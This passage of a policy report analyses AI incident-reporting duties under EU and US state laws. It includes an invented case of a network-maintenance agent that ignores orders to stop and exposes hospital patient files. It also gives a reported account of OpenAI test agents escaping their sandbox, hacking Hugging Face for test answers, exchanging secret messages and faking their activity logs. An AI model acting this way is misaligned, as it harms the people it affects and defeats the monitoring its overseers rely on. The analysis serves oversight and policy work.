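A wider definition in California would cover more of the incidents that worried Newsom, but it would no longer match the definitions in New York and Illinois. At present, a developer can decide once whether an event qualifies in all three states. If California alone added loss-of-control incidents without injuries, the developer would have to report them there within 15 days but would not have to report them to New York or Illinois, which have the shorter deadline. The definitions would differ until the other two legislatures amended their laws.

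### Should each state write its own reporting law?

Defenders of state laws see them as a way to gather evidence while the federal government decides what to do. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that policymakers who regulate early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies disclose what they know about the risks and giving public bodies ways to verify it. *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience could then inform federal policy, and notes that SB 53 has already inspired the New York and Illinois laws.

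Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do offer some criticism in the report, writing that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Too little information is a significant weakness in an experiment meant to produce evidence. The narrow reporting threshold means few reports, and outside researchers cannot use public-records laws to obtain them.

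The main objection to state-by-state regulation is that it multiplies duties with no way to combine them. The duties in all three laws are explicitly cumulative, meaning that they add to a developer's obligations under other laws. A report to Illinois therefore does not satisfy New York's law, even though the deadline and contents are nearly the same. California and Illinois have restricted local governments from adding their own rules for frontier developers, but neither can stop another state from doing so. If ten more states copied New York's law, a developer could have to file at least ten more reports within the same three days.

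For now, filing takes little work, because a developer can send almost the same paragraph to four offices and few events will meet the threshold. Capitol News Illinois calls the combined effect "a de facto national standard". The phrase fits the shared definition, but the states have different deadlines and different rules for when a suspected incident is reportable, so their records of the same event may not match.

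Newsom has called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework, or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would extend reporting to the rest of the country but let states keep stricter rules. Developers would then report to both a federal body and the states, unless the states accepted the federal report instead, which all three laws allow under certain conditions.

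## A worked example: one incident, every deadline

This section applies the AI laws of the EU and the three US states to a single invented failure. It then applies older laws on personal data, network security and listed companies that the same failure can trigger.

A frontier developer in California sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks. The agent runs on the developer's own frontier model and on its own servers. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, earns more than $500 million a year and trades on a US stock exchange. Its customers include a hospital in Leipzig, Germany, and another in Peoria, Illinois. Events unfold as follows, with all times in UTC:

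- Monday 1 March 2027, 05:00. Staff at both hospitals find that they cannot open patient records. The agent, which had instructions to install updates, has rewritten the access rules, and it keeps working after staff order it to stop.
- 1 March, 09:00. The developer learns that its agent caused both outages and copied patient files to an unprotected folder on the developer's servers. It estimates that the files concern 4,000 patients, 2,500 of them in Leipzig and 1,500 in Peoria.
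- 1 March, 11:00. The developer tells both hospitals about the files.
- Friday 5 March. Both hospitals have their networks running again.
- Sunday 7 March, 09:00. The developer learns that a patient died on 3 March because the Leipzig hospital had to turn her ambulance away. Doctors there had established the link the day before.
- Monday 15 March. The developer's engineers find a second folder, with the files of another 16,000 patients in Peoria.
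- Tuesday 20 April. The developer completes its corrective measures.

### The EU's AI Act

The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement on 1 March, so the Code's deadlines run from that day. The type of harm determines which one applies:

- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure: 1 March + 2 days = 3 March
- serious cybersecurity breach: 1 March + 5 days = 6 March
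- death: 1 March + 10 days = 11 March
- infringement of fundamental rights, through the exposed patient files: 1 March + 15 days = 16 March

On 3 March the hospitals are still offline and nobody knows whether they will recover everything, so the developer cannot tell whether the disruption is irreversible. The safe course is to send the AI Office one report that day covering the outages and the exposed files. The disruption later turns out to be reversible, so the deadline was probably 6 March.

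The deadline for reporting the death is less certain, so a cautious company would use the earliest of three possible dates, 11 March. The Code, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts the ten days from when the developer learns of the model's involvement "in the incident". If the outage and the death are one incident, the developer has until 11 March, four days after it hears of the death. If the death is a separate incident, the deadline is 17 March. The developer could also argue that it has already filed its initial report and can report the death in the first four-weekly update, on 31 March.

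The update is due on 31 March (3 March + 28 days) in any case. The next would be due on 28 April, but the developer resolves the incident before then, so only the final report remains, due by 19 June (20 April + 60 days).

Article 73, the separate duty for high-risk systems, requires no report in March 2027 because no system is legally high-risk until December. After that, in sectors that already report under the EU's network-security rules, the European Commission's draft guidance would limit the duty to fundamental-rights infringements, according to Latham & Watkins. For a similar failure of a high-risk system in a hospital, that would mean reporting the exposed files under Article 73 but not the outage or the death.

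### California, New York and Illinois

On 1 March, none of the state laws clearly requires a report. The agent has escaped its users' control, but loss of control counts only when it causes death or bodily injury, and the developer knows of neither. The news on 7 March changes this:

- New York and Illinois: 09:00 on 7 March + 72 hours = 09:00 on Wednesday 10 March, which is 04:00 in New York and 03:00 in Illinois
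- California: 7 March + 15 days = 22 March

The deadline in New York and Illinois could be earlier, because the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act both allow the 72 hours to start from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A regulator could argue that the company had good reason to believe somebody had been hurt once it knew two hospitals had lost their patient records. The reports would then have been due at 09:00 on 4 March.

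The 24-hour rule for imminent danger has little effect in this case. Patients are in the most danger between 1 and 5 March, but the developer doesn't yet know of any injury, so on a literal reading it doesn't know of a critical safety incident. By the time it learns of the death, the networks are running again. If the hospitals had still been offline on 7 March, the developer would have had until 09:00 on 8 March to alert an appropriate authority.

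Oddly, Illinois receives a report because a patient died in Germany. The outage in Peoria would not have required one on its own, because it caused no known injury.

Federal officials might also expect to be notified. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in 2026, has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Three federal agencies have also published voluntary practices under which the agent's behaviour would probably be a "control incident", in which an AI system takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The timeline below leaves out such voluntary notices because they have no fixed deadline.

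### South Korea and China

Neither country requires a report in this case. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their safety work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. If the folder had held South Koreans' files, the country's data-protection law might have required a notice within 72 hours.

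China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to organisations that run networks or provide services through them in mainland China. The developer in this example does neither, so the rules do not apply to it. If it did either, and its agent had caused an incident there that the rules class as "relatively major" or worse, the deadlines would be far shorter than any in the EU or the United States. An ordinary network operator has four hours, so a company that learned of the incident at 09:00 would have to report by 13:00. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour.

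### Network-security and data-protection notices

Most of the older duties fall on the hospitals. The European Union's NIS2 Directive (2022), its main law on network security, requires larger organisations in sectors such as health and energy to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe operational disruption or considerable damage to other people. The Leipzig hospital must send:

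- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware: 05:00 on 1 March + 24 hours = 05:00 on 2 March
- a fuller notification within 72 hours: 05:00 on 4 March
- a final report within one month of that notification: 4 April, if the hospital sent the notification on 4 March

In Germany, these go through a portal that the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) set up with the federal civil protection office, according to Inside Privacy's *Germany Transposes NIS 2 Directive*.

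The developer might also have to file the same three reports. NIS2 covers managed service providers, which are companies that run or maintain other organisations' networks. A developer that sells an agent for network maintenance is arguably one of them. Such a company reports in the EU country where it has its main establishment or, if it has none in the EU, where it has its legal representative. That country could have no connection to the incident. The first report would be due at 09:00 on 2 March, a day before the report to the AI Office.

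Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how data is used, called the controller, must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller about every breach, however small the risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A hospital is normally the controller of its patient records, and *Hacker attacks on hospitals*, a guide by the law firm SMP, confirms that German clinics must send the notice themselves. The Leipzig hospital would therefore report to Saxony's data protection commissioner and would normally have to tell the affected patients too. The developer, as processor, meets its duty with its call at 11:00 on 1 March.

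Even this simple deadline has two possible start times. SMP advises clinics that the 72 hours start at the first relevant suspicion. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, sets a later start in *Guidelines 9/2022*. It considers a controller aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty. If staff suspected at 05:00 that the fault had affected patient data, SMP's reading gives a deadline of 05:00 on 4 March. On the EDPB's reading, the hospital became aware when the developer called, so it has until 11:00 that day. A hospital could safely aim for the earlier time, but the EDPB's view carries more weight.

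If the developer had used any of the files for its own purposes, such as training, it would be a controller and would owe its own GDPR notices. This duty can apply to companies outside the EU, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the EDPB's guidance. If the developer had no establishment in the EU, it would have to notify an authority in every member state where affected patients live. The Commission has proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours, but the change was not yet law when the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

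In the United States, the Peoria hospital must notify the federal Department of Health and Human Services under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). For a breach that affects at least 500 people, this notice is due within 60 days of discovery, here by 30 April. The hospital then has five business days under Illinois law, until 7 May, to notify the state's Attorney General. It must also tell the patients and, for a breach of this size, the local media.

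### The notice to investors

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents publicly on Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In this case only the developer is listed, so only the developer has to disclose under this rule.

The rule covers unauthorised events on or through the company's own information systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. The exposed folder on the developer's servers probably meets this test, and the SEC has said that an accident can qualify. If the agent had only locked staff out of the hospitals' systems, without copying anything to the developer's servers, the case for filing would be weaker.

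The company has four business days from the day it decides that the incident is material, and it must decide without unreasonable delay. If it decides on Monday 8 March, the day after it learns of the death, the deadline is Friday 12 March.

### Fifteen filings

The table assumes that the developer takes the cautious date for reporting the death, and that each organisation files on the last permitted day.

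| Due (UTC) | Who files | Recipient | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 05:00 | Leipzig hospital | BSI, early warning | 1 March, 05:00 + 24 hours |
| 3 March | Developer | AI Office, initial report | 1 March + 2 days |
| 4 March, 05:00 | Leipzig hospital | BSI, notification | 1 March, 05:00 + 72 hours |
| 4 March, 11:00 | Leipzig hospital | Saxony's data protection commissioner | 1 March, 11:00 + 72 hours |
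| 10 March, 09:00 | Developer | New York's Department of Financial Services | 7 March, 09:00 + 72 hours |
| 10 March, 09:00 | Developer | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 7 March, 09:00 + 72 hours |
| 10 March, 09:00 | Developer | Illinois Attorney General | 7 March, 09:00 + 72 hours |
| 11 March | Developer | AI Office, report of the death | 1 March + 10 days |
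| 12 March | Developer | SEC | 8 March + 4 business days |
| 22 March | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 7 March + 15 days |
| 31 March | Developer | AI Office, update | 3 March + 4 weeks |
| 4 April | Leipzig hospital | BSI, final report | 4 March + 1 month |
| 30 April | Peoria hospital | Department of Health and Human Services | 1 March + 60 days |
| 7 May | Peoria hospital | Illinois Attorney General | 30 April + 5 business days |
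| 19 June | Developer | AI Office, final report | 20 April + 60 days |

Three organisations make 15 filings to nine authorities. The developer makes nine of them, the Leipzig hospital four and the Peoria hospital two. Eight of the 15 filings fall under the AI laws.

The total rises to 18 if the developer is a managed service provider under NIS2. Sending a German authority a copy of the Code reports would add more. So would CIRCIA, a US law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours once its rules apply. The count also leaves out letters to patients, insurers and other customers.

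### How honest reports come to conflict

Suppose that every report contains the best figures its author has that day, and that nobody sends an optional correction. An official who could see all the files on 25 March would find this:

| Authority | Date of latest report | Deaths linked to the incident | Patients whose files were exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | 4 March | 0 | 2,500 |
| Saxony's data protection commissioner | 4 March | 0 | 2,500 |
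| New York and Illinois AI offices | 10 March | 1 | 4,000 |
| AI Office | 11 March | 1 | 4,000 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 22 March | 1 | 20,000 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | None yet | – | – |

Everyone has reported honestly and on time. The German offices have no death on file because the Leipzig hospital reported two days before its doctors linked the death to the outage. California has the highest patient count because its longer deadline let the developer include the folder it found on 15 March. Saxony's figure is lower because it covers only the Leipzig patients. It is still correct, but a reader who did not know its scope could mistake it for an early estimate of the total.

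Some of these differences disappear, but others may be permanent. The AI Office gets the new patient count on 31 March, and the BSI should learn of the death by 4 April. New York and Illinois have the shortest deadline but could have the least accurate account by summer. The developer is allowed to amend its reports there but does not have to, so the figure of 4,000 could stay on file indefinitely.

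The authorities may also file the same event under different headings. For Saxony it is a data breach, for the BSI a security incident, and for the three states a loss of control that caused a death. An official searching the BSI's records for AI failures might not find it unless the hospital had mentioned the agent. The dates can differ too. For the hospital, the incident began at 05:00 on 1 March, but it became reportable in California only because of a death two days later.

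### What the conflicts can cost

The first practical problem is double counting. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an incident summary due every January, so this case would first appear in the January 2028 summary. It would appear in New York's summary the same month and in Illinois's a year later. Anyone who added up the three anonymised summaries would count three incidents and three deaths, and could not easily spot the mistake. NIS2 creates a fourth entry, because each member state sends anonymised figures to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months. A shared reference number would prevent most of this double counting without changing any deadline.

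Conflicting reports can also lead emergency teams to respond to the wrong problem. The NIS2 early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act. Suppose the Leipzig hospital sends its warning at 07:00 on 1 March, four hours before the developer calls, and states in good faith that it suspects an attack. The BSI might then look for an intruder and warn other hospitals about one, when the useful advice would be to switch off the agent. The hospital can correct its warning immediately, but its next compulsory report is not due until 4 March. The AI Office could know the real cause by 3 March, and the Code requires the developer to recommend what authorities should do. But the developer's report would not necessarily go to the BSI, which is helping the hospital.

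Lawyers will compare the reports as well. The patient's family could ask why the developer reported no deaths on 3 March and one on 11 March. Investors could ask why the number of patients reported on 15 March was five times higher than in the public SEC filing of 12 March. The company has a good answer to both questions, but it may have to give it in court, after both sides have spent months examining who knew what and when.

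Legal protection for reports is uneven. Under NIS2, the mere act of notifying must not increase an organisation's liability. The Commission considers that reporting a serious incident under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. The reporting sections of the three state laws contain no similar assurance. They exempt reports from public-records requests, but that alone does not stop a court from ordering the company to hand them over.

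A developer can reduce these risks by dating every figure and labeling it provisional. It can also send each correction to all recipients, even when the law does not require it. Companies have a reason to hesitate, because each amended report gives plaintiffs another document to quote.

### How heavy is the burden?

The case for simplification rests mainly on timing. The developer in the example has five filings due between 10 and 12 March, and the engineers who can explain what the agent did must also make sure it cannot do it again. Taylor Wessing argues that different timelines, templates and thresholds add to the stress of the first hours and days after a cyber incident. Besides filling in the forms, someone must decide which laws apply, often before the facts are clear. In this case, that depends on questions such as whether an outage is irreversible and whether an agent that ignores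 an order is out of control.

Hospitals have made the same complaint. In comments on Germany's draft NIS2 law, the country's hospital federation objected that the definition of a significant incident includes events that could cause considerable harm, as events in healthcare regularly could (DKG, 2025). A hospital has 24 hours to work out whether an event qualifies. The federation asked for a single reporting procedure for network security and critical infrastructure, with officials, not hospitals, deciding which law a report came under and settling borderline cases. The joint portal meets part of that request.

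However, the US state laws on AI will rarely add to the reporting work. If the ambulance had reached Leipzig in time and nobody had been hurt, the four state filings and the report of the death to the AI Office would not be required. Ten filings would remain, six of them from the hospitals under laws unrelated to AI. Even when the state laws apply, merging the four short filings into one would save the developer perhaps an hour or two, much less than it would spend on the root cause analysis for the AI Office.

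Reporting can also bring help. Under NIS2, the authority must respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible. It must give initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage. A hospital with a small IT team may gain more from this response than it loses by writing the warning. Developers have no right to comparable help under the AI laws.

Defenders of separate reports also argue that authorities can check them against one another. This argument is persuasive when the reports have different authors. The Leipzig hospital knows how long its wards were without records and what happened to its patients, while the developer knows which commands the agent ran. If the developer reported that the outage ended on 3 March and the hospital reported 5 March, officials would have a reason to investigate. The developer's own reports to New York, Illinois and California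 offer a weaker check, though differences between them could reveal that the company had changed its story. Either check works only if officials compare the files, which none of the three state laws requires them to do. Merging the developer's reports would therefore lose little, but replacing the hospital's report with the developer's would remove an independent account of the incident.

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of reporting an AI incident, so any claim that the burden is heavy or trivial is a judgement. The closest figure is for network security. According to Inside Privacy, the German government estimates that its NIS2 law will cost the economy about €2.3 billion a year, plus €2.2 billion in one-time costs, and the BSI expects the law to apply to roughly 29,500 companies. That is about €78,000 a year per company. But the estimate covers the whole law, including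 security measures and staff training, which companies must pay for even if they never have an incident to report.

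## The Hugging Face breach: reported in Brussels, below the threshold in California

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and reached the internet. They then broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU, but California's law did not require a report.

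### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. Public accounts give this order of events:

- 11 to 13 July: The agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered them, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
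- By 21 July: Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The Decoder reports that it did so before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. OpenAI had also informed the European Commission privately, according to a Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public that models it was testing had carried out the attack.
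- 31 July: Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI, and with Anthropic about breaches of its own, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- 10 August: California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the breach fell below the reporting threshold.
- 26 August: Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It covers 26 June to 13 July. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices in late July and returned twice in August, according to METR (2026).

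Under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI had five days to report a cybersecurity breach after learning that its models were involved, so its deadline was 26 July at the latest. A private notice before 21 July would have met this requirement if it contained the Code's seven items, but an informal call or email might not have been enough.

The US federal government had no equivalent office to receive such reports. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires developers to report such breakouts. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The White House's Super Intelligence Force did not put an official in charge of designing a process for developers to alert the federal government until October.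 Hoefer identifies him as Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering.

A federal bill inspired partly by such incidents would not have required a report of the breach either. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the Hugging Face breach as an example of AI evading human control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

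### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September 2026. The office told the site that the law is not meant to make every AI company's cybersecurity incidents reportable.

Most of SB 53's definition depends on death, injury or catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. KQED gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations. But that exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it probably would not have applied to OpenAI's test of hacking skills.

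This leaves some room to argue that the breach qualified. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A regulator could treat this as deception of OpenAI's monitoring, but it would also have to conclude that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is much harder to argue. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs.

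State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislative committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. But the state's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, may leave the breach out, even though it was one of the events that led Newsom to order a review of the law.

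### Did the EU require OpenAI's report?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model during testing, and about whether the breach was serious enough to report.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The test was internal and the model was unreleased. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made a similar argument to Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

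However, OpenAI said that more than one model was involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of small technology companies, points out that Sol has been released and is available in Europe. If Sol was already on sale there when the test took place, an exemption for work before release would not cover its part in the breach. OpenAI could reply that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. The Act has no rule for an incident caused jointly by a released model and an unreleased one.

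A Commission official told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that never releasing a model exempts it.

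The Commission's position makes practical sense, since a breach does the same damage to its victim whether or not the model was on sale. But it is harder to reconcile with Article 2(8), which depends on when a company tests a model, not where the test has effects, so a court might well side with Scannell.

The second dispute is about harm. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably fits none of the outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The hardest outcome to rule out is an infringement of fundamental rights. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If Europeans' personal data was exposed, the case that the breach had to be reported would be stronger.

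Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made the breach reportable but may not cover future incidents. If they are right, the breach was covered because of its particular facts. The Act would be much harder to apply to an attack by unreleased models alone on a company with no European customers.

OpenAI's decision to file does not settle either dispute, because a company can report out of caution without accepting that it had to. Its clearest reason to report was the Code of Practice, which it had signed and which covers a model's development and sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The report is therefore best seen as one OpenAI had agreed to make, whether or not the Act required it. This affects enforcement, because the Commission would have no basis for fining a company over a late report that the Act never required.

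### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office does not have to rely on what companies volunteer. Providers that ignore its formal requests for information, or give incomplete or misleading answers, face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the requests' title as "Simple request for information". The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

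The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she told the Commission's panel of scientific advisers that one topic was whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, as Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

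OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin summarises. The AI Office did not make that judgement in a published decision. It is unclear whether the documents included OpenAI's incident report.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the requests to the two companies in October, which would make them a later round than the one in August. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. The question about EU organisations suggests that the companies had left something out of the information they supplied. Under the Code, even an initial report must identify the victim or affected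 group, though a developer may not know where all the victims are.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as investigating the two companies. In December, however, a European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter said that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

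Those proceedings might concern risk assessment rather than reporting. The same people told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address. A case on this basis would face the same objection about testing.

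On 14 October, the day Virkkunen spoke publicly about the EU's requests, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also sent both companies demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Within a few months of the breach, OpenAI was therefore answering to EU and US officials who had not received the same first report.

### The German-language website and RubyGems

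Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public in September, and in both cases outside researchers found them.

In the first, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They used it for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they disclosed it. Nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm.

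The second incident concerns RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had not received a formal report, according to a Commission spokesperson.

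News reports conflict over whether OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that it had. Euractiv wrote later in the month that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Both outlets appear to rely on remarks by the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier. He may have answered a question about the wiki by talking about the Hugging Face report. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and distinguishes all three incidents.

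Regnier also declined to say when OpenAI sent the report the Commission did receive, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents narrowly, since it reported only the worst of the three incidents. OpenAI may also have other reasons. It disputes what the researchers say happened at RubyGems, and it may regard all three incidents as testing that the Act exempts. Even on the researchers' account, a failed attack on RubyGems would be a near miss, which the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes.

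The Commission had published a template for serious-incident reports in November 2025, but the template does not help when a developer decides it has nothing to report. According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen's scientific advisers warned in October that many incidents may go unreported. OpenAI has announced an internal framework for faster reporting. It has also announced further cases of what it calls misalignment, in which its models took unexpected actions.

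### What each authority's file would show

The table shows what each authority would have on file about OpenAI's three incidents, judging from public accounts up to early December 2026.

| Authority | Hugging Face | German-language wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | A formal report and OpenAI's replies to its requests | Probably no formal report | No formal report, but contact with OpenAI |
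| California's Office of Emergency Services | A finding that the breach was below the threshold | No report required on the known facts | No report required on the known facts |
| California's Attorney General | An investigation | Nothing known | Nothing known |
| FBI | A notice from Hugging Face | Nothing known | Nothing known |
| FTC | Documents it has demanded about safety incidents | Possibly the same documents | Possibly the same documents |

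The AI Office's formal reports list one serious incident involving OpenAI, while the emergency office's compulsory reports list none. The FBI's first record of the breach presumably described a break-in by an unknown attacker, because Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. Each record could be accurate and still, read alone, give a misleading picture of OpenAI's year.

The files could contain different accounts of the Hugging Face breach itself. The EU's form calls for an incident's start date, and this one has at least three possible dates. The attack on Hugging Face started on 11 July, the outside investigation covers events from 26 June, and OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The right date depends on whether the incident is the attack or the loss of control that led to it. Press accounts of the incident's length also vary, from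 "a matter of hours" in KQED to roughly four days in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

OpenAI later found that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder. The AI Office should have learned this from the updates that the Code requires every four weeks. Hugging Face's original notice to the FBI could not have included it, so the FBI would have needed to hear it from OpenAI or the other platforms.

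### How GovAI's recommendations would have changed the record

GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote and the think tank published on 18 September, uses the Hugging Face breach to illustrate the weaknesses of current reporting rules. It makes seven recommendations:

1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
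4. make it easier to trace an agent to its developer
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours for early and candid reports
7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

Reporting near misses would have changed the EU's record the most. If the researchers are right about RubyGems, the attempted attack was a near miss, and the takeover of the wiki arguably was too. In California, where reportable harm usually means injury or catastrophe, the result would depend on how the near-miss rule was worded. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers were never likely to hurt anyone. Adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition, as Newsom's order suggested, would cover the breach more reliably.

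The same recommendation would add the most paperwork. From January 2027, an incident that meets the threshold in the EU and all three states must go to five offices, because Illinois has two. If all of these governments required reports of near misses, three incidents like OpenAI's would need 15 initial reports, five for each incident, whereas OpenAI appears to have filed one.

That total assumes each incident counts once. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board before the Hugging Face breach and that 700 joined the attack. A near-miss rule would therefore have to specify whether this was one event or hundreds. The rule could also let developers group related incidents, as the Code already does in some cases. One grouped report to each office would reduce the 15 reports to five. A company of OpenAI's size could manage either number. OpenAI wrote in a 2025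 letter to Newsom about state AI rules, quoted by Fortune (2026), that large firms can absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often cannot.

Extending the reporting rules to evaluation and internal use would have settled the EU's dispute over testing. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach anyway, so the change would not have added a filing for that incident, but the company could no longer have relied on the exemption for the other two incidents. The change would have made little difference in California, where SB 53 already covers internal use and the obstacle to reporting was the type of harm.

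An independent investigation takes up engineers' time but adds no routine filings. It might have revealed more than the one OpenAI allowed. According to Mission Local, the investigators from METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The period they examined also began on 26 June, after the events at RubyGems and at least part of the wiki takeover. An investigator who could choose the dates might have connected all three incidents, but state law would not have provided such an investigator. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep.

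Better tracing would have helped in July, when Hugging Face took several days to learn whose agents had attacked it. It would also have started the Code's five-day period sooner. Rules on preserving data might have helped establish what happened at RubyGems. Neither measure requires an extra report, although earlier and more reliable tracing would probably reveal more reportable incidents.

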